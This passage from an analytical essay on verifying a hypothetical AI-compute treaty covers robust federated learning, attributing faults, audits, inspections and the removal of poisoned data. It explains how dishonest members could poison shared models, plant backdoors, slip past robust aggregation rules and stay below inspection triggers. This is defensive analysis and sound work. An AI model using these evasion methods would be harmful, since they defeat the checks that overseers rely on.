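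Nobody can measure *B* from the updates in a real system, because the liars' updates are among them. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) is the most encouraging work on this problem. It derives *B*² instead of assuming a value, for regression, where a model predicts a number such as a site's power draw. *B*² shrinks in proportion to 1/*τ*, where *τ* is the number of fresh records each member uses per round. With enough records, the separate limit on *B* disappears, and the only remaining condition is that fewer than half the members lie. An error remains that depends on how much the right answers differ between members, and more records don't remove it.

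I doubt that the seven states could rely on this result. It assumes new data in every round, but the states would reuse the same records. For simple linear prediction models, it also assumes that the inputs vary in the same way for every honest member. For more complex models, it assumes that all honest members have the same mix of inputs. In the chiller example, three honest states have no records of the type of building in question, and collecting more records of other buildings wouldn't help them.

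### Hiding inside honest variation

A robust rule can only discount an update for being unusual, so the more honest updates vary, the more a dishonest member can distort its own without being discounted. It can keep its updates within the honest range but shift them slightly in the same direction every round. Over hundreds of rounds these shifts add up, while honest deviations partly cancel out. Tripathi and colleagues point out that rules that treat each parameter separately, such as the median, can also miss a change that is tiny in every parameter but large in total. For example, a shift of 0.001 in each of 1.3 million parameters moves the model a Euclidean distance of about 1.1.

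Dishonest members can skew the combined update by copying an honest member. Suppose members A, B and C honestly send +1, and D and E honestly send −1. The honest average is 0.2. If F and G copy D, four of the seven updates are −1, so the median is −1. No filter can pick out F and G, because their updates are identical to D's. Karimireddy and colleagues tested this attack with 5 of 25 members copying an honest one. When members' data were similar, training with the median reached 90.8% accuracy. When the data differed, accuracy was 64.3% with the median, 37.3% with Krum and 92.7% with plain averaging.

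Ergisi and colleagues respond by giving less weight to updates that are suspiciously alike. That makes copying harder, but two honest neighbours with similar grids and buildings might also look like colluders.

### What mixing and bucketing gain and cost

Since the spread of honest updates is the problem, designers have tried to reduce it before applying a robust rule. Karimireddy and colleagues proposed *bucketing*, in which the coordinator randomly divides the updates into groups of *s*, averages each group, and applies the rule to the averages. This divides the variance by *s*, but one dishonest member corrupts its whole group's average, so the dishonest share can grow *s*-fold. For example, seven states in groups of two make four groups, one with a single member. Two dishonest states in different groups corrupt half of the averages, which is enough to defeat the median. Without bucketing,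 the median could have tolerated three dishonest states.

*Nearest-neighbour mixing*, the deterministic method in *Fixing by Mixing*, replaces each update with the average of its *n* − *f* nearest updates, including itself. In the worked example, each honest state's five nearest updates are the five honest ones, so all five become (2, 2). F and G each become (−1.4, −1.6). The trimmed mean of the mixed updates is (2, 2), up from (1.7, 1.7) without mixing. Mixing reduces *κ* for several rules to the same order as the ideal.

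Mixing also has drawbacks. The coordinator has to compare every pair of updates, and two honest states with unusual data can drop out of everyone else's average, as F and G did. Wang and colleagues also cite a result that mixing improves robustness when the dishonest share is below *κ* / (8 + 9*κ*), which is always less than one ninth. One liar among seven exceeds that limit, so the result does not cover the treaty, though mixing may still help.

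Another approach is to give each member a partly separate model. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which members train the main body of a model together while each fits its own final layer to its own data. Under the paper's assumptions, this removes the lasting error caused by differences between members. It suits hospitals that each want good predictions for their own patients. In the treaty, though, the final layer classifies an image as "data centre" or "cold store", and the other six members can hardly let G train the layer used to classify G's buildings.

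### An audit of hospital consortia

Researchers usually test rules for combining updates by dividing a standard image collection among 20 to 100 artificial members. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, instead used medical data from real institutions and kept each institution's records separate.

| Dataset | Members | Largest share | Smallest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 4 hospitals | 40.9% (Cleveland) | 6.2% (Switzerland, 30 patients) |
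| Breast cancer survival | 6 regions | 28.6% (Northeast) | 4.6% (Canada, 40 patients) |
| Skin lesion images | 6 centres | 53.4% (9,930 images) | 1.9% (351 images) |

Malkani compared eight rules: plain averaging, the median, the trimmed mean, Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan, the geometric median and centred clipping. All but Krum had two versions, one weighting members equally and one weighting them by their number of records. Every institution and every pair of institutions took a turn as the attacker, over 54,214 training runs in total. The rules' requirements for the number of members ruled out Bulyan everywhere, and Krum and Multi-Krum for the four hospitals.

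Weighting by records improves accuracy when everyone is honest. On the skin images, it raised the accuracy of plain averaging from 49.6% to 54.8%, counting every type of lesion equally. But a weighted median returns the value at which half of the total weight is reached, and a centre with 53.4% of the weight always supplies that value. The largest centre therefore determined the model even when nobody attacked, and the other five had practically no influence. For one of them, accuracy on its own patients was 74.3% under weighted averaging but 43.1% under the weighted median. When the largest centre attacked, the weighted median adopted its update in full, and overall accuracy dropped to about 12%, close to random guessing. This happened even though the six centres easily met the median's count condition.

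#### Lost data or a successful attack?

When a large hospital turns dishonest, the other members lose its honest data and receive its false updates. Malkani separated the two effects by repeating each training run without the hospital, while the remaining members processed exactly the same batches of records. The drop from the full honest run to this control is due to the missing data, and any further drop under attack is due to the false updates. The table shows both drops, in percentage points, for attacks by the largest skin centre.

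| Rule | Loss from missing data | Damage from the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10.6 | 8.5 |
| Median | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 9.1 | 2.3 |
| Geometric median | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| Centred clipping | 10.4 | 2.9 |
| Weighted median | 11.4 | 25.1 |
| Weighted trimmed mean | 12.1 | 3.0 |

Under the four unweighted robust rules, missing data accounted for a loss of 7.5 to 10.4 points and the attack for only 2.3 to 3.8. Someone who saw only the total drop of 11 to 13 points might have rejected a defence that was working. The pattern was stronger in the heart data. When Cleveland or Hungary attacked, the median, geometric median and centred clipping lost 15.0 to 19.1 points from missing data and at most 2.6 from the attack. In the breast cancer data, where no region dominates, the attack usually did more harm than the missing data.

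The weighted trimmed mean did well because it counts each member equally when choosing which values to drop, and applies the weights only to the values that remain. Malkani recommends this order for anyone using weights. The seven states could do the same, so that a state with many buildings would have more influence on the model without controlling it.

#### Who pays when everyone is honest

The unweighted rules gave less influence to whichever institution sent the most unusual updates. In the heart data this was Switzerland, the smallest hospital, which had only 49% to 66% of an equal member's influence. In the skin data it was the largest centre, which had 48% under the median and 43% under the geometric median, while the smallest centre gained influence. So the rules favour typical members, with no consistent advantage for large or small ones. Under the treaty, a state with an unusual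 power grid would lose influence over the shared model.

Some methods reduced accuracy much more than others. On the skin images, unweighted centred clipping scored 49.4%, almost the same as plain averaging, while the median scored 44.3% and Krum 23.2%. On the breast cancer data, Krum selected the update from the 40 Canadian patients more than four times as often as it would have under equal selection, and it scored 13 points lower than averaging.

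A defence can also harm the worst-off member. One mild attack on the heart data stayed within the normal spread of honest updates and barely affected any honest hospital under plain averaging. Under the median, the same attack lowered the worst-served honest hospital's score by 9.5 points. This drop was not visible in the average over all hospitals, so Malkani advises checking each hospital's results separately.

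Hospitals still had good reason to take part. A hospital that stayed out lost up to 34.4 points of accuracy on its own patients in the heart data, and up to 42.0 in the skin data. But in the skin consortium under the weighted median or geometric median, the five smaller centres lost at most 0.7 points by leaving, because the largest centre already outweighed them.

The audit covers only three datasets with four or six institutions, and its models are small. For the skin images, Malkani trained only a final linear layer on top of a fixed image model, so larger networks may behave differently. The breast cancer results are noisy because the test data include only 32 deaths. The damage figures exclude one well-known type of attack because it is built partly from the attacker's own honest update, which would have blurred the comparison with the control. Malkani also assumes that hospitals report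 their number of records truthfully. G would have an incentive to exaggerate, since it could control a weighted median by claiming more records than the other six states combined.

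## Attribution: telling a liar from an honest outlier

A combining rule can give an unusual hospital less influence without deciding whether it is lying. Blaming a member takes more, because the accusers have to establish three premises:

1. The report is false.
2. The member caused the error, rather than an intruder or a faulty device.
3. The member did so deliberately.

Suppose G's meters show 50 megawatts and the other six states suspect the true figure is 60. To support the first premise, they need a measurement that G doesn't control, such as a foreign satellite's thermal image. G's best reply is that the other measurement may be wrong. On the Airbus out of Bilbao, the computers rejected the only working sensor because it disagreed with the rest.

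Signatures and seals on the meter support the second premise, but G can answer that somebody broke into its systems. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007) point out in *PeerReview* that a computer may misbehave because its hardware or software failed, an attacker took it over, or its operator tampered with it. These causes can look the same from outside. The Chernobyl dispute stalled at this point, since a soil survey showed that the radiation readings were almost certainly false but did not show whether a hacker or a malfunction had caused them.

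Evidence for the third premise usually comes from patterns and motives. If honest errors are equally likely to go either way, the chance that G's last eight errors would all favour G is 1 in 256. But a badly calibrated meter also errs in the same direction every time. A cable that bypasses the meter is much better evidence, because it's hard to install one by accident.

A treaty could drop the third premise and make each state responsible for whatever its devices send. Haeberlen and colleagues apply the same rule to computers, and expect the threat of public embarrassment to make organisations maintain their software more carefully. The rule seems fair if the penalty is an extra inspection, but much less fair if it is expulsion.

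### Faults that leave proof

Equivocation is the easiest fault to prove, because two contradictory reports signed by G are enough to convince any outsider. G can still claim that somebody stole its key, so the treaty should state in advance that each member is responsible for its own key.

A member who gives everyone the same false input creates no such contradiction. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. Others can expose the error only with outside information.

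Between these cases lies a member that receives correct data and then breaks the agreed procedure. Suppose B has 10 units of computer storage to lend and promises 8 to A and 5 to C. Each promise looks fine to its recipient, and only A and C together can see that B has promised 13. PeerReview is a system for catching such faults automatically:

- Every member logs each message it sends or receives. Each entry carries a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from that entry and the previous hash, so changing one entry changes all later hashes.
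- With every message, the sender includes its latest hash and signs it, which commits it to its whole log up to that point.
- Recipients pass the signed hashes to the sender's *witnesses*, other members whose job is to check it. If B keeps one log for A and another for C, the witnesses will find hashes that don't fit into a single chain.
- The witnesses rerun B's program on the inputs in its log and compare the results with what B actually sent. A mismatch, together with B's signature, is proof that anyone can check.

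PeerReview calls a member *exposed* if there is proof against it and *suspected* if it leaves a request unanswered. A suspected member can clear itself by answering, since a message may only have been delayed. Until then, the others can refuse to deal with it.

An honest member is never exposed, however many of the others lie, because nobody can forge its signature. Catching a dishonest one requires at least one honest party among the member and its witnesses. If all six other states act as witnesses to G, a single honest one is enough. Larger systems can save work by accepting a small risk. With 1,000 members of which up to a fifth are dishonest, complete certainty takes 200 witnesses per member. If the designers accept a 1% chance that some member has only dishonest witnesses, the number they need is

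ln(1 − 0.99^(1/1000)) / ln 0.2 ≈ 7.2

which rounds up to 8.

PeerReview can enforce only the rules it is given. If the treaty let each state decide which of its buildings count as data centres, a state that counted none would pass every check. The witnesses also need to see a member's inputs to rerun its program, and G is unlikely to show its rivals its raw grid data.

### Conflicting decisions and selective silence

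Agreement protocols fail when too many members are dishonest, but the failure may leave enough evidence to identify some of them. *BFT Protocol Forensics* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) examines how much evidence remains. In PBFT, the first practical protocol of this kind, a group of seven states needs five signatures for a decision. Suppose D, E, F and G conspire, and A receives a signed decision that G is compliant while B receives one that G is not. The two decisions carry ten signatures from seven states, so at least three states signed both. Honest states vote only once per round, so the states that signed both are guilty.

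The proof is harder if the decisions come from different rounds, because an honest state may change its vote after seeing evidence that enough others haven't settled on the first answer. Sheng and colleagues show that the signed version of PBFT still yields proof. In general, with *n* = 3*t* + 1 members and up to 2*t* of them dishonest, one honest member's records are enough to convict *t* + 1 of the dishonest members.

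Another version of PBFT authenticates some messages with shared secret keys. Anyone who can check such a message could also have forged it, so the records may not prove who lied. Both versions are equally safe with up to two dishonest states, so designers who compare only how many dishonest states each tolerates could easily pick the wrong one.

Protocols that rely on punctual messages can tolerate three dishonest states out of seven instead of two. But Sheng and colleagues prove that if such a protocol fails, with *n* = 2*t* + 1, the records can be used to prove the guilt of at most one culprit. Voting groups overlap less in these protocols, since two groups of four out of seven may have only one member in common.

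Members can also sabotage a decision by staying silent, which leaves no signed message as evidence. *Accountable Liveness* (Lewis-Pye et al., 2025) compares this kind of stalling with causing contradictory decisions. Suitable protocols can prove who caused contradictory decisions even if all but two members are dishonest. The paper proves that stalling can be attributed only if fewer than half the members are dishonest and messages are late less than half the time.

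G could also ignore A and B while answering everyone else. To C, this looks the same as A and B pretending not to hear from G. If the states allow for two liars, both explanations fit, and more messages between C and the others can't show which is true. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Vigil* that a lone member can always ignore up to *f* others without giving outsiders grounds to blame it.

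Requiring only slightly more than *f* accusers is dangerous too, because ordinary network faults produce complaints. Cheng and colleagues found that with 2% of messages lost, a threshold of *f* + 1 accusers led to false accusations against 91.2% of honest members. Requiring a majority reduced this to 0.002%. The seven states report every few months, so they also have time to resend a missing file through a third state before anyone complains.

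### Naming the cheat in a private computation

States that won't show each other their data could use *secure multiparty computation*, in which members calculate a joint result while keeping their inputs secret. In many such protocols, a member can stop the whole computation without being identified by sending a malformed message, and G could do this every quarter.

*Secure Multi-Party Computation with Identifiable Abort* (Ishai, Ostrovsky and Zikas, 2015) studies protocols that reveal at least one cheat whenever they stop early. *Efficient Constant-Round MPC with Identifiable Abort and Public Verifiability* (Baum, Orsini and colleagues) presents a faster protocol of this kind that works even if most members are dishonest. Members commit in advance to the secret values they will use. If a check fails, they open a limited number of these commitments, which shows whose message was wrong. The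 honest members can then exclude the cheat and start again. With a public bulletin board, outsiders can also check the result or identify the cheat.

Some protocols narrow down the suspects without always identifying the liar. In *SLIDE* (2026), a failed check exposes either a dishonest member or a *disputing pair*, two members who contradict each other. If A says that G sent it a bad value and G denies it, the other five members know that at least one of the two is lying, but not which.

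Members can also be blamed when the servers that merge their data are at fault. *TAPAS* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2026) describes an earlier two-server system in which an honest server couldn't tell whether a member had sent bad data or the other server had falsely reported a failed check. In the paper's own design, the parties sign what they have sent and received before the merging starts, so a server that later cheats leaves evidence against itself. *MPC with Publicly Identifiable Abort from Pseudorandomness and Homomorphic Encryption* (Rivinius, 2025) offers a similar guarantee to clients who hand their computation to outside servers, while requiring little computing from the clients themselves.

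None of these methods checks the inputs, so G can still enter 50 megawatts.

| Fault | Dishonest members the method can bear | Among seven states |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the agreed procedure (PeerReview) | All but one of the member and its witnesses | Six |
| Conflicting decisions, signed PBFT | 2*t* of 3*t* + 1, convicting *t* + 1 | Four, convicting three |
| Conflicting decisions, protocols with *n* = 2*t* + 1 | At most one convicted | At most one convicted |
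| Stalling, on a mostly punctual network | Fewer than half | Three |
| Cheating within a private computation | Even a majority | Four or more |
| False input | No proof, even with one liar | None |

### Statistical evidence against a false input

To show that an input is false, accusers have to argue from probabilities. The simplest method is an outlier test, which flags the member whose data differ most from everyone else's. *Automating aggregation strategy selection in federated learning* (2026) tries to avoid false alarms by repeating the test and flagging only members that land in the most divergent tenth at least four times. This removes flukes, but an honest state with an unusual power grid can still be flagged because its data will be unusual every time.

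Ben Ghali, Coatrieux and Bellafqira (2025) report in *FL-CLEANER* that an earlier method, FedCAM, scored honest members with the most distinctive data similarly to attackers. FedCAM also rejects everyone whose score is worse than average, which removes about half the participants in each round. Their own method instead builds up a cluster of trusted members, and it wrongly rejected fewer than 1% of honest ones. They tested it on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, which are much simpler than a power grid.

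A better test would be whether a member's data caused a particular error. Suppose inspectors discover that the shared model has misclassified G's secret data centre as a cold store. With provenance records, the states could retrain the model several times, leaving out a different member's data each time, and see when the error disappears.

Leaving out one member at a time works against a lone poisoner but fails if F and G submitted the same poisoned records. Either member's records are enough to cause the error, so removing only one set changes nothing and both members look innocent. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen when just two members hold the same poison. The seven states could also leave out every pair, which takes 21 more rounds of training, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of conspirators. UTrace instead measures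 how much each member's data pushed the model towards the error, so one culprit's records don't hide the effect of another's.

That measure can still point at honest members. A state with thousands of real cold stores will also have pushed the model towards answering "cold store". Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, separate the two cases with a second score. The first measures how far each member's updates moved the model towards calling the misclassified building a cold store:

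score = −Σ step size × (gradient of the loss · member's update)

The sum runs over the saved training rounds. The loss is low when the model answers "cold store" for that building, so a member's score rises when its update lowers the loss. The second score uses the same formula but replaces the building with an unrelated input, which can be random, also labelled "cold store". A state with many real cold stores tends to score high on both, while a poisoner scores high mainly on the first.

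The method works only if someone first notices the error and the old updates are still available. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) notes that tracing methods for federated learning typically assume that somebody stored this information during training. The seven states can easily arrange that if they do so before training starts. They also have to prevent false complaints, since a member could make up an error to incriminate a rival. Even a correct trace establishes only whose records caused the error. It can't show whether G mislabelled 300 buildings on purpose or hired a careless contractor.

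### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false accusations if lying is rare. Suppose a treaty has 20 members, and in any quarter there is a 10% chance that one of them is lying. The test catches a liar 90% of the time and flags an honest member 1% of the time.

Of 1,000 quarters, 100 have a liar, and the test catches the liar in 90 of them. The test also wrongly flags 1% of the honest members it checks. The 900 quarters without a liar have 20 honest members each, which produces 180 false flags (900 × 20 × 0.01). The 100 quarters with a liar have 19 honest members each, which produces another 19. Only 90 of the 289 flags, or 31%, are correct.

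Now suppose everyone who is flagged takes a second test, equally accurate and independent of the first. It flags 81 of the 90 liars but only about 2 of the 199 honest members, so about 98% of the members flagged twice are liars. But nine liars whom the first test caught now escape.

It matters a great deal that the second test is independent of the first. If an honest member failed the outlier test because its grid is unusual, another outlier test on the same data will probably flag it again. The last row below assumes that half of the wrongly flagged members also fail the second test.

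| Evidence | True flags | False flags | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 90 | 199 | 31% |
| Two independent tests | 81 | 2 | 98% |
| Two related tests | 81 | 100 | 45% |

A thermal image would be a better second test of G's meters than reanalyzing the same readings, though a hot summer could distort both the power draw and the image. Jia and colleagues' second score is useful for the same reason, since it checks directly for the innocent explanation.

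The result also depends on how common lying is. If the chance of a liar were 1% per quarter instead of 10%, only 4% of single flags and about 80% of double flags would be true. Nobody knows this chance for states under a treaty, so any precise probability of guilt rests partly on a guess. Rose and colleagues warn that false accusations could bring legal consequences for innocent data owners, and they aim for few false alarms even if that means missing some culprits.

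### Planted checks and random audits

The states can get firmer evidence by setting test cases whose answers they already know. Suppose each state has to label satellite pictures with the locations removed, and the other six mix in pictures of buildings they have inspected. If G keeps applying the label "cold store" to known data centres that have the unusual chiller, the other six will notice.

If one in twenty of the buildings that G mislabels is a planted check, G has a 95% chance of mislabelling at least one check within 60 false labels (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). Planted checks therefore work well against poisoning, which usually takes many false records, but they are nearly useless against a lie about a single building. They also fail if G can recognise them. One wrong label could be an honest mistake, so the states should look for a run of errors in the same direction.

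A random audit doesn't depend on suspicion. Suppose inspectors visit each state with a probability of 20% per quarter, and a visit always uncovers any lie. G's chance of getting caught is 20% if it lies in one quarter and 83% if it lies in eight (1 − 0.8⁸). If the penalty is again ten times the gain, a 20% audit rate should be enough to deter G from lying even once.

The draw must be impossible to predict or steer. Each of the seven states could seal a number from 0 to 6. After all seven have opened their numbers, they would divide the total by seven and use the remainder to pick the state to visit. If even one honest state chooses at random, the result is random. G could still refuse to open its number if it disliked the likely outcome, so the treaty should require inspectors to visit any state that refuses.

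Audits also help the states calibrate their other tests. The 1% false-alarm rate in the calculation above is an assumption, and the states can measure it only by inspecting members that turn out to be honest. This takes many inspections, since 300 of them would produce only about three false alarms at that rate.

### What an inspection can settle

An inspector who finds 10,000 chips in G's secret building has shown that G's register is false, whatever the meters read. If the inspector also finds a cable bypassing the meter, G will struggle to blame a fault. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often substitute for technical checks that aren't yet feasible.

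Inspections also protect innocent members. If G doctors images to show cooling towers on C's warehouse, inspectors will find no towers and no chips there. This clears C but doesn't show who doctored the images.

Inspectors need to know where to look, however. Baker and colleagues suggest using satellite images and open sources to find suspect sites before sending anyone. G might also move its chips in the days before a visit, or refuse entry. Like an unanswered request in PeerReview, a refusal justifies suspicion until G complies, but it doesn't prove what is in the building.

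Inspections are less conclusive when a treaty restricts how members use their chips. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, while one cluster of chips can train medical models or cyberweapons. Inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, and the people best able to do that may earn $500,000 to $3 million a year in the AI industry, while international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000.

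### Inspections that no state has to request

In the Uppsala proposal of June 2026, Andersson Sundén and colleagues combine their monitoring network with two kinds of inspection. Ordinary inspections would follow an anomaly or a member's request, or happen routinely at the most important facilities. Certain anomalies in computing data would also trigger challenge inspections automatically, so no state would have to accuse a country with a powerful patron.

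The base-rate calculation supports the idea. A test whose flags are true only 31% of the time is far too weak to convict anyone, but it's good enough for choosing where to send an inspector. With 20 members, it would lead to 289 inspections in 1,000 quarters, or a little more than one a year. Most would find nothing, but that is a small burden for catching 90% of the liars.

The numbers change if the system tests individual sites. If it covered as many data centres as the IAEA covers nuclear facilities, more than 1,300, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 13 false alarms each time the test ran. Quarterly tests would add about 52 unnecessary visits a year, which seems manageable next to the agency's roughly 3,000 annual field verifications. Daily tests would add more than 4,700. The proposal's practicality depends heavily on how the triggers are calibrated, which Andersson Sundén and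 colleagues leave open.

Setting the threshold could also bring back the politics that the triggers are meant to avoid. A great power that would once have shielded its ally from an accusation could instead demand a high threshold. Still, members would have to agree on the threshold before knowing whom it would affect, which is easier than finding a state willing to accuse a particular violator.

G could still forge an anomaly to send inspectors to C. To reduce this risk, the states could require independent measurements from two members to show an anomaly before it triggers an inspection. If each measurement has the accuracy assumed above, the false-alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, but the chance of catching a real violation also falls, from 90% to 81%. G would then need an accomplice, such as F, to set off an inspection of C with forged data.

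G will also study the trigger and try to stay below it, for example by splitting its chips among ten small sites. If the trigger relies on the shared model, the poisoned records that trained the model to overlook a certain chiller will also keep the trigger from going off. The states would therefore still need random visits, including to places where the model detects nothing unusual.

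## Exclusion: when removing a member helps and when it harms

Suppose inspectors find the 10,000 chips and the bypass cable, and G can no longer plausibly deny that it lied. The other six members can respond in several ways, and expulsion is the most drastic.

| Measure | What it does | What the six lose | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a report | Leaves one report out of one result | One report | Put the report back |
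| Lowering a weight | Reduces G's influence on every result | Little | Raise the weight |
| Suspending a vote | Ends G's say in joint decisions, while its duties continue | Perhaps some of G's cooperation | Vote again |
| Removing past data | Takes the effect of G's records out of the shared model | G's honest records | Retrain with the records, if the six kept them |
| Expulsion | Ends G's rights and its duties | G's meter readings, its chip register and any right to inspect | G has to agree to rejoin |

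The six can combine these measures. For example, they could take away G's vote and delete its training records but still require it to send meter readings and admit inspectors.

### What a removal does to the margin of safety

Agreement in the general case requires *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1. Removing a member lowers *n* by one, but it lowers *f* only if that member was a liar.

| Before | Member removed | After | Members needed | Agreement still guaranteed? |
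|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 members, 2 liars | a liar | 6 members, 1 liar | 4 | yes |
| 7 members, 2 liars | an honest member | 6 members, 2 liars | 7 | no |
| 4 members, 1 liar | the liar | 3 members, no liar | 1 | yes, but not if another member starts lying |
| 4 members, 1 liar | an honest member | 3 members, 1 liar | 4 | no |

The margin, *n* − (3*f* + 1), is the number of honest members the group can lose before the guarantee fails. Removing a liar raises it by two, and removing an honest member lowers it by one, so removals help on average if more than a third of the members removed are liars. In the earlier example of a treaty with 20 members, only 31% of the members that failed a single test were liars. Expelling all of them would change the margin by an average of 0.31 × 2 − 0.69 × 1 = −0.07 per removal, leaving the treaty slightly weaker. Of the members that failed two independent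 tests, 98% were liars, so each removal would add an average of 1.94.

Majority votes require *n* ≥ 2*f* + 1. Removing a faulty member raises the margin, *n* − 2*f*, by one, and removing an honest member lowers it by one, so more than half of the removals must be correct for the margin to grow.

Seven states with two liars cannot rely on averages, because their margin is zero. They can still reach agreement with G as a member, but mistakenly expelling one honest state would end that guarantee. Expelling G would leave six states with a margin of only two while F remains. That isn't enough to tolerate a new liar, because an honest member that turns dishonest lowers the margin by three. To tolerate one, the states would have to remove F as well, leaving five honest members.

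### How many votes a removal should take

Suppose the accused state can't vote on its own removal. If innocent C is accused, F and G vote to remove it, and the other four voters are honest. If guilty G is accused, F votes to keep it, and the other five are honest.

| Votes needed | Honest states that must err to remove innocent C | Honest states that must doubt to save guilty G |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 4 |
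| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | none, as F's vote is enough |

If *f* of the *n* members are liars, they can't force a removal by themselves when it takes at least *f* + 1 votes, and they can't block one that every honest member supports when it takes at most *n* − *f*. For seven states and two liars, that means three, four or five votes. Five seems right for expulsion, because expelling an honest state breaks the guarantee, while failing to expel a liar doesn't. Three or four would be enough for ignoring a report, which is easy to undo. Even a five-vote threshold gives less protection than one would expect from the table if the honest states all rely on the same doctored image.

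The states also have to agree on when a removal takes effect. If A and B have dropped G from their copies of the model while C and D still count G, the four states are again working with different data. The removal votes should therefore go through the same agreement procedure as the reports.

### The poison stays behind

Expelling G stops it from supplying more false data, but the shared model will still classify G's building as a cold store. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, measured the effects that remain after malicious members are expelled. In their main experiment, 20 members, six of them malicious, trained a model to recognise handwritten digits. In one version, the six planted a backdoor triggered by a small white square. When the six were removed, the backdoor worked 99.8% of the time.

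One remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without the expelled members' data. Retraining cut the backdoor's success rate to 0.3%, but the remaining 14 members had to repeat all 200 rounds of training. *Machine unlearning* needs less computation. It adjusts the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain data.

Zhao and colleagues' method first averages each expelled member's last ten updates to estimate the direction in which that member was pushing the model. It then searches for a nearby direction that would do more damage on a small set of clean data, and subtracts the result from the model. After ten such rounds, the remaining members resume ordinary training. The backdoor's success rate fell to 0.5%, and the whole process took 50 rounds and less than a third of the time needed for retraining.

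The seven states could meet the method's requirements by saving everyone's updates and using their jointly inspected buildings as the clean data. But the method assumes that malicious members push the model in a consistent direction. If G poisoned the model early and then behaved well, its last ten updates would reveal little. *FedUP* (2025), built for groups in which just under half the members are malicious, has the same weakness because it uses only the model weights from the last round before the removal.

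Other evidence is less encouraging. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, found that none of eight unlearning methods removed every kind of poison, even with a complete list of the poisoned samples and up to a tenth of the computing used in the original training. The simplest method, which just continues training on the clean data, did well against poison that degraded the model generally. It raised an image classifier's accuracy from 81.7% to 87.7%, compared with 89.2% after retraining. But it typically failed against targeted attacks, even when overall accuracy looked fine.

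Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they support with experiments on simpler models. Poisoned samples move a model further than ordinary ones do, so undoing their effect takes more steps. They also move it in a direction nearly at right angles to anything the clean data would teach, so more training on clean data does little to reverse the change. If so, an unlearning method has to use the poison itself, which may be why Zhao and colleagues got better results with the attackers' own updates. *MUBox* (2025) compared methods on mislabelled data and backdoors and found that results also vary with the type of attack.

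#### When the six find only part of the poison

Retraining fully removes the harm only if all the poisoned data is removed first. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, the experimenters manipulated 1% of the training data, and retraining failed to undo the harm even when they knew 80% of the manipulated samples. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, explain why backdoors are especially hard to remove. Randomly mislabelled samples that stay in the data harm only the model's answers about those samples. Samples with a backdoor trigger all teach the model the same association, so a few remaining ones are enough for it to relearn the backdoor.

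If the seven states tracked which state supplied each record, they can delete all 10,000 of G's records without having to find the 300 false ones. But if F secretly submitted some pictures with the same white square, retraining without G would bring the backdoor back. The six remaining states would also lose G's 9,700 honest records, and in Malkani's hospital study, losing a large member's data often did more harm than that member's attack.

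Schoepf and colleagues designed their own method on the assumption that some poison will remain. It adds new neurons to the model, steers the corrupted behaviour into them during further training, and then switches them off. It worked well on image classifiers whether the defenders had found 10% of the corrupted data or all of it. The method in *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) nearly eliminates backdoors without the original training data, using a small set of new examples that resemble the suspected poison. But the six could hardly make such examples if they had never noticed the white square.

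G might also prepare for its own expulsion. *Hard to Forget* (2021) shows that a contributor can choose its data so that some unlearning methods later take much longer to remove that data.

Training one model per member avoids nearly all of this. The six would delete G's model and count the remaining six votes. No trace of G's records would be left unless F had copied them. States that expect to expel a member have a good reason to choose this design from the start, despite its lower accuracy.

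### Why keep a known liar inside

Once the six know that G lies, its lies do little harm to the estimate. They can give its readings no weight and exclude it from votes, which leaves one liar among six voters, just as expulsion would. If G stays in the treaty, it still has to send its meter readings and chip register and admit inspectors, whereas outside the treaty it could report nothing. Even false readings are useful, because G has to keep them consistent with foreign satellite images, its earlier reports and what inspectors saw on their last visit.

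Excluding G might also defeat the treaty's purpose. A to F limit their own AI development because G does the same, and G may be the state that worries them most. A system that covered only the other six would not check the one state known to have hidden a data centre. The IAEA kept asking Iran for declarations even after concluding that Iran had run an undeclared programme.

The main argument for expulsion is deterrence. Suppose G has an even chance of getting caught, values its vote at half of what it would gain by cheating, and values membership as a whole at three times that gain. If the worst penalty is losing its vote, its expected loss is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 times the gain, so cheating is worthwhile. If the penalty is expulsion, the expected loss is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 times the gain, so cheating isn't worthwhile. If a proven cheat stays in the treaty, other members such as F may also conclude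 that lying carries little penalty.

Expulsion also protects the shared result by cutting off G's access to the other states' reports, which suspending its vote would not do. While G is a member, it can run those reports through its own copy of the model and test every forgery before submitting it. The other six could stop sending G their data while still demanding G's, but G would probably refuse to be the only state under observation.

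On balance, the six should take away G's influence first and expel it only as a last resort. The deterrence argument for expulsion is strongest before anyone has cheated, but afterwards the six mostly need information about G's buildings. The case for expulsion is stronger if G stops sending data and turns inspectors away, because the six would then lose little by expelling it.

### Syria and the chemical weapons watchdog

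The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has 193 member states and verifies that they have given up chemical weapons. Syria joined in October 2013. Within a year, a joint mission with the United Nations had removed all the weapons Syria had declared, but OPCW (2024) notes that doubts remained about whether it had declared everything.

#### The findings and the vote

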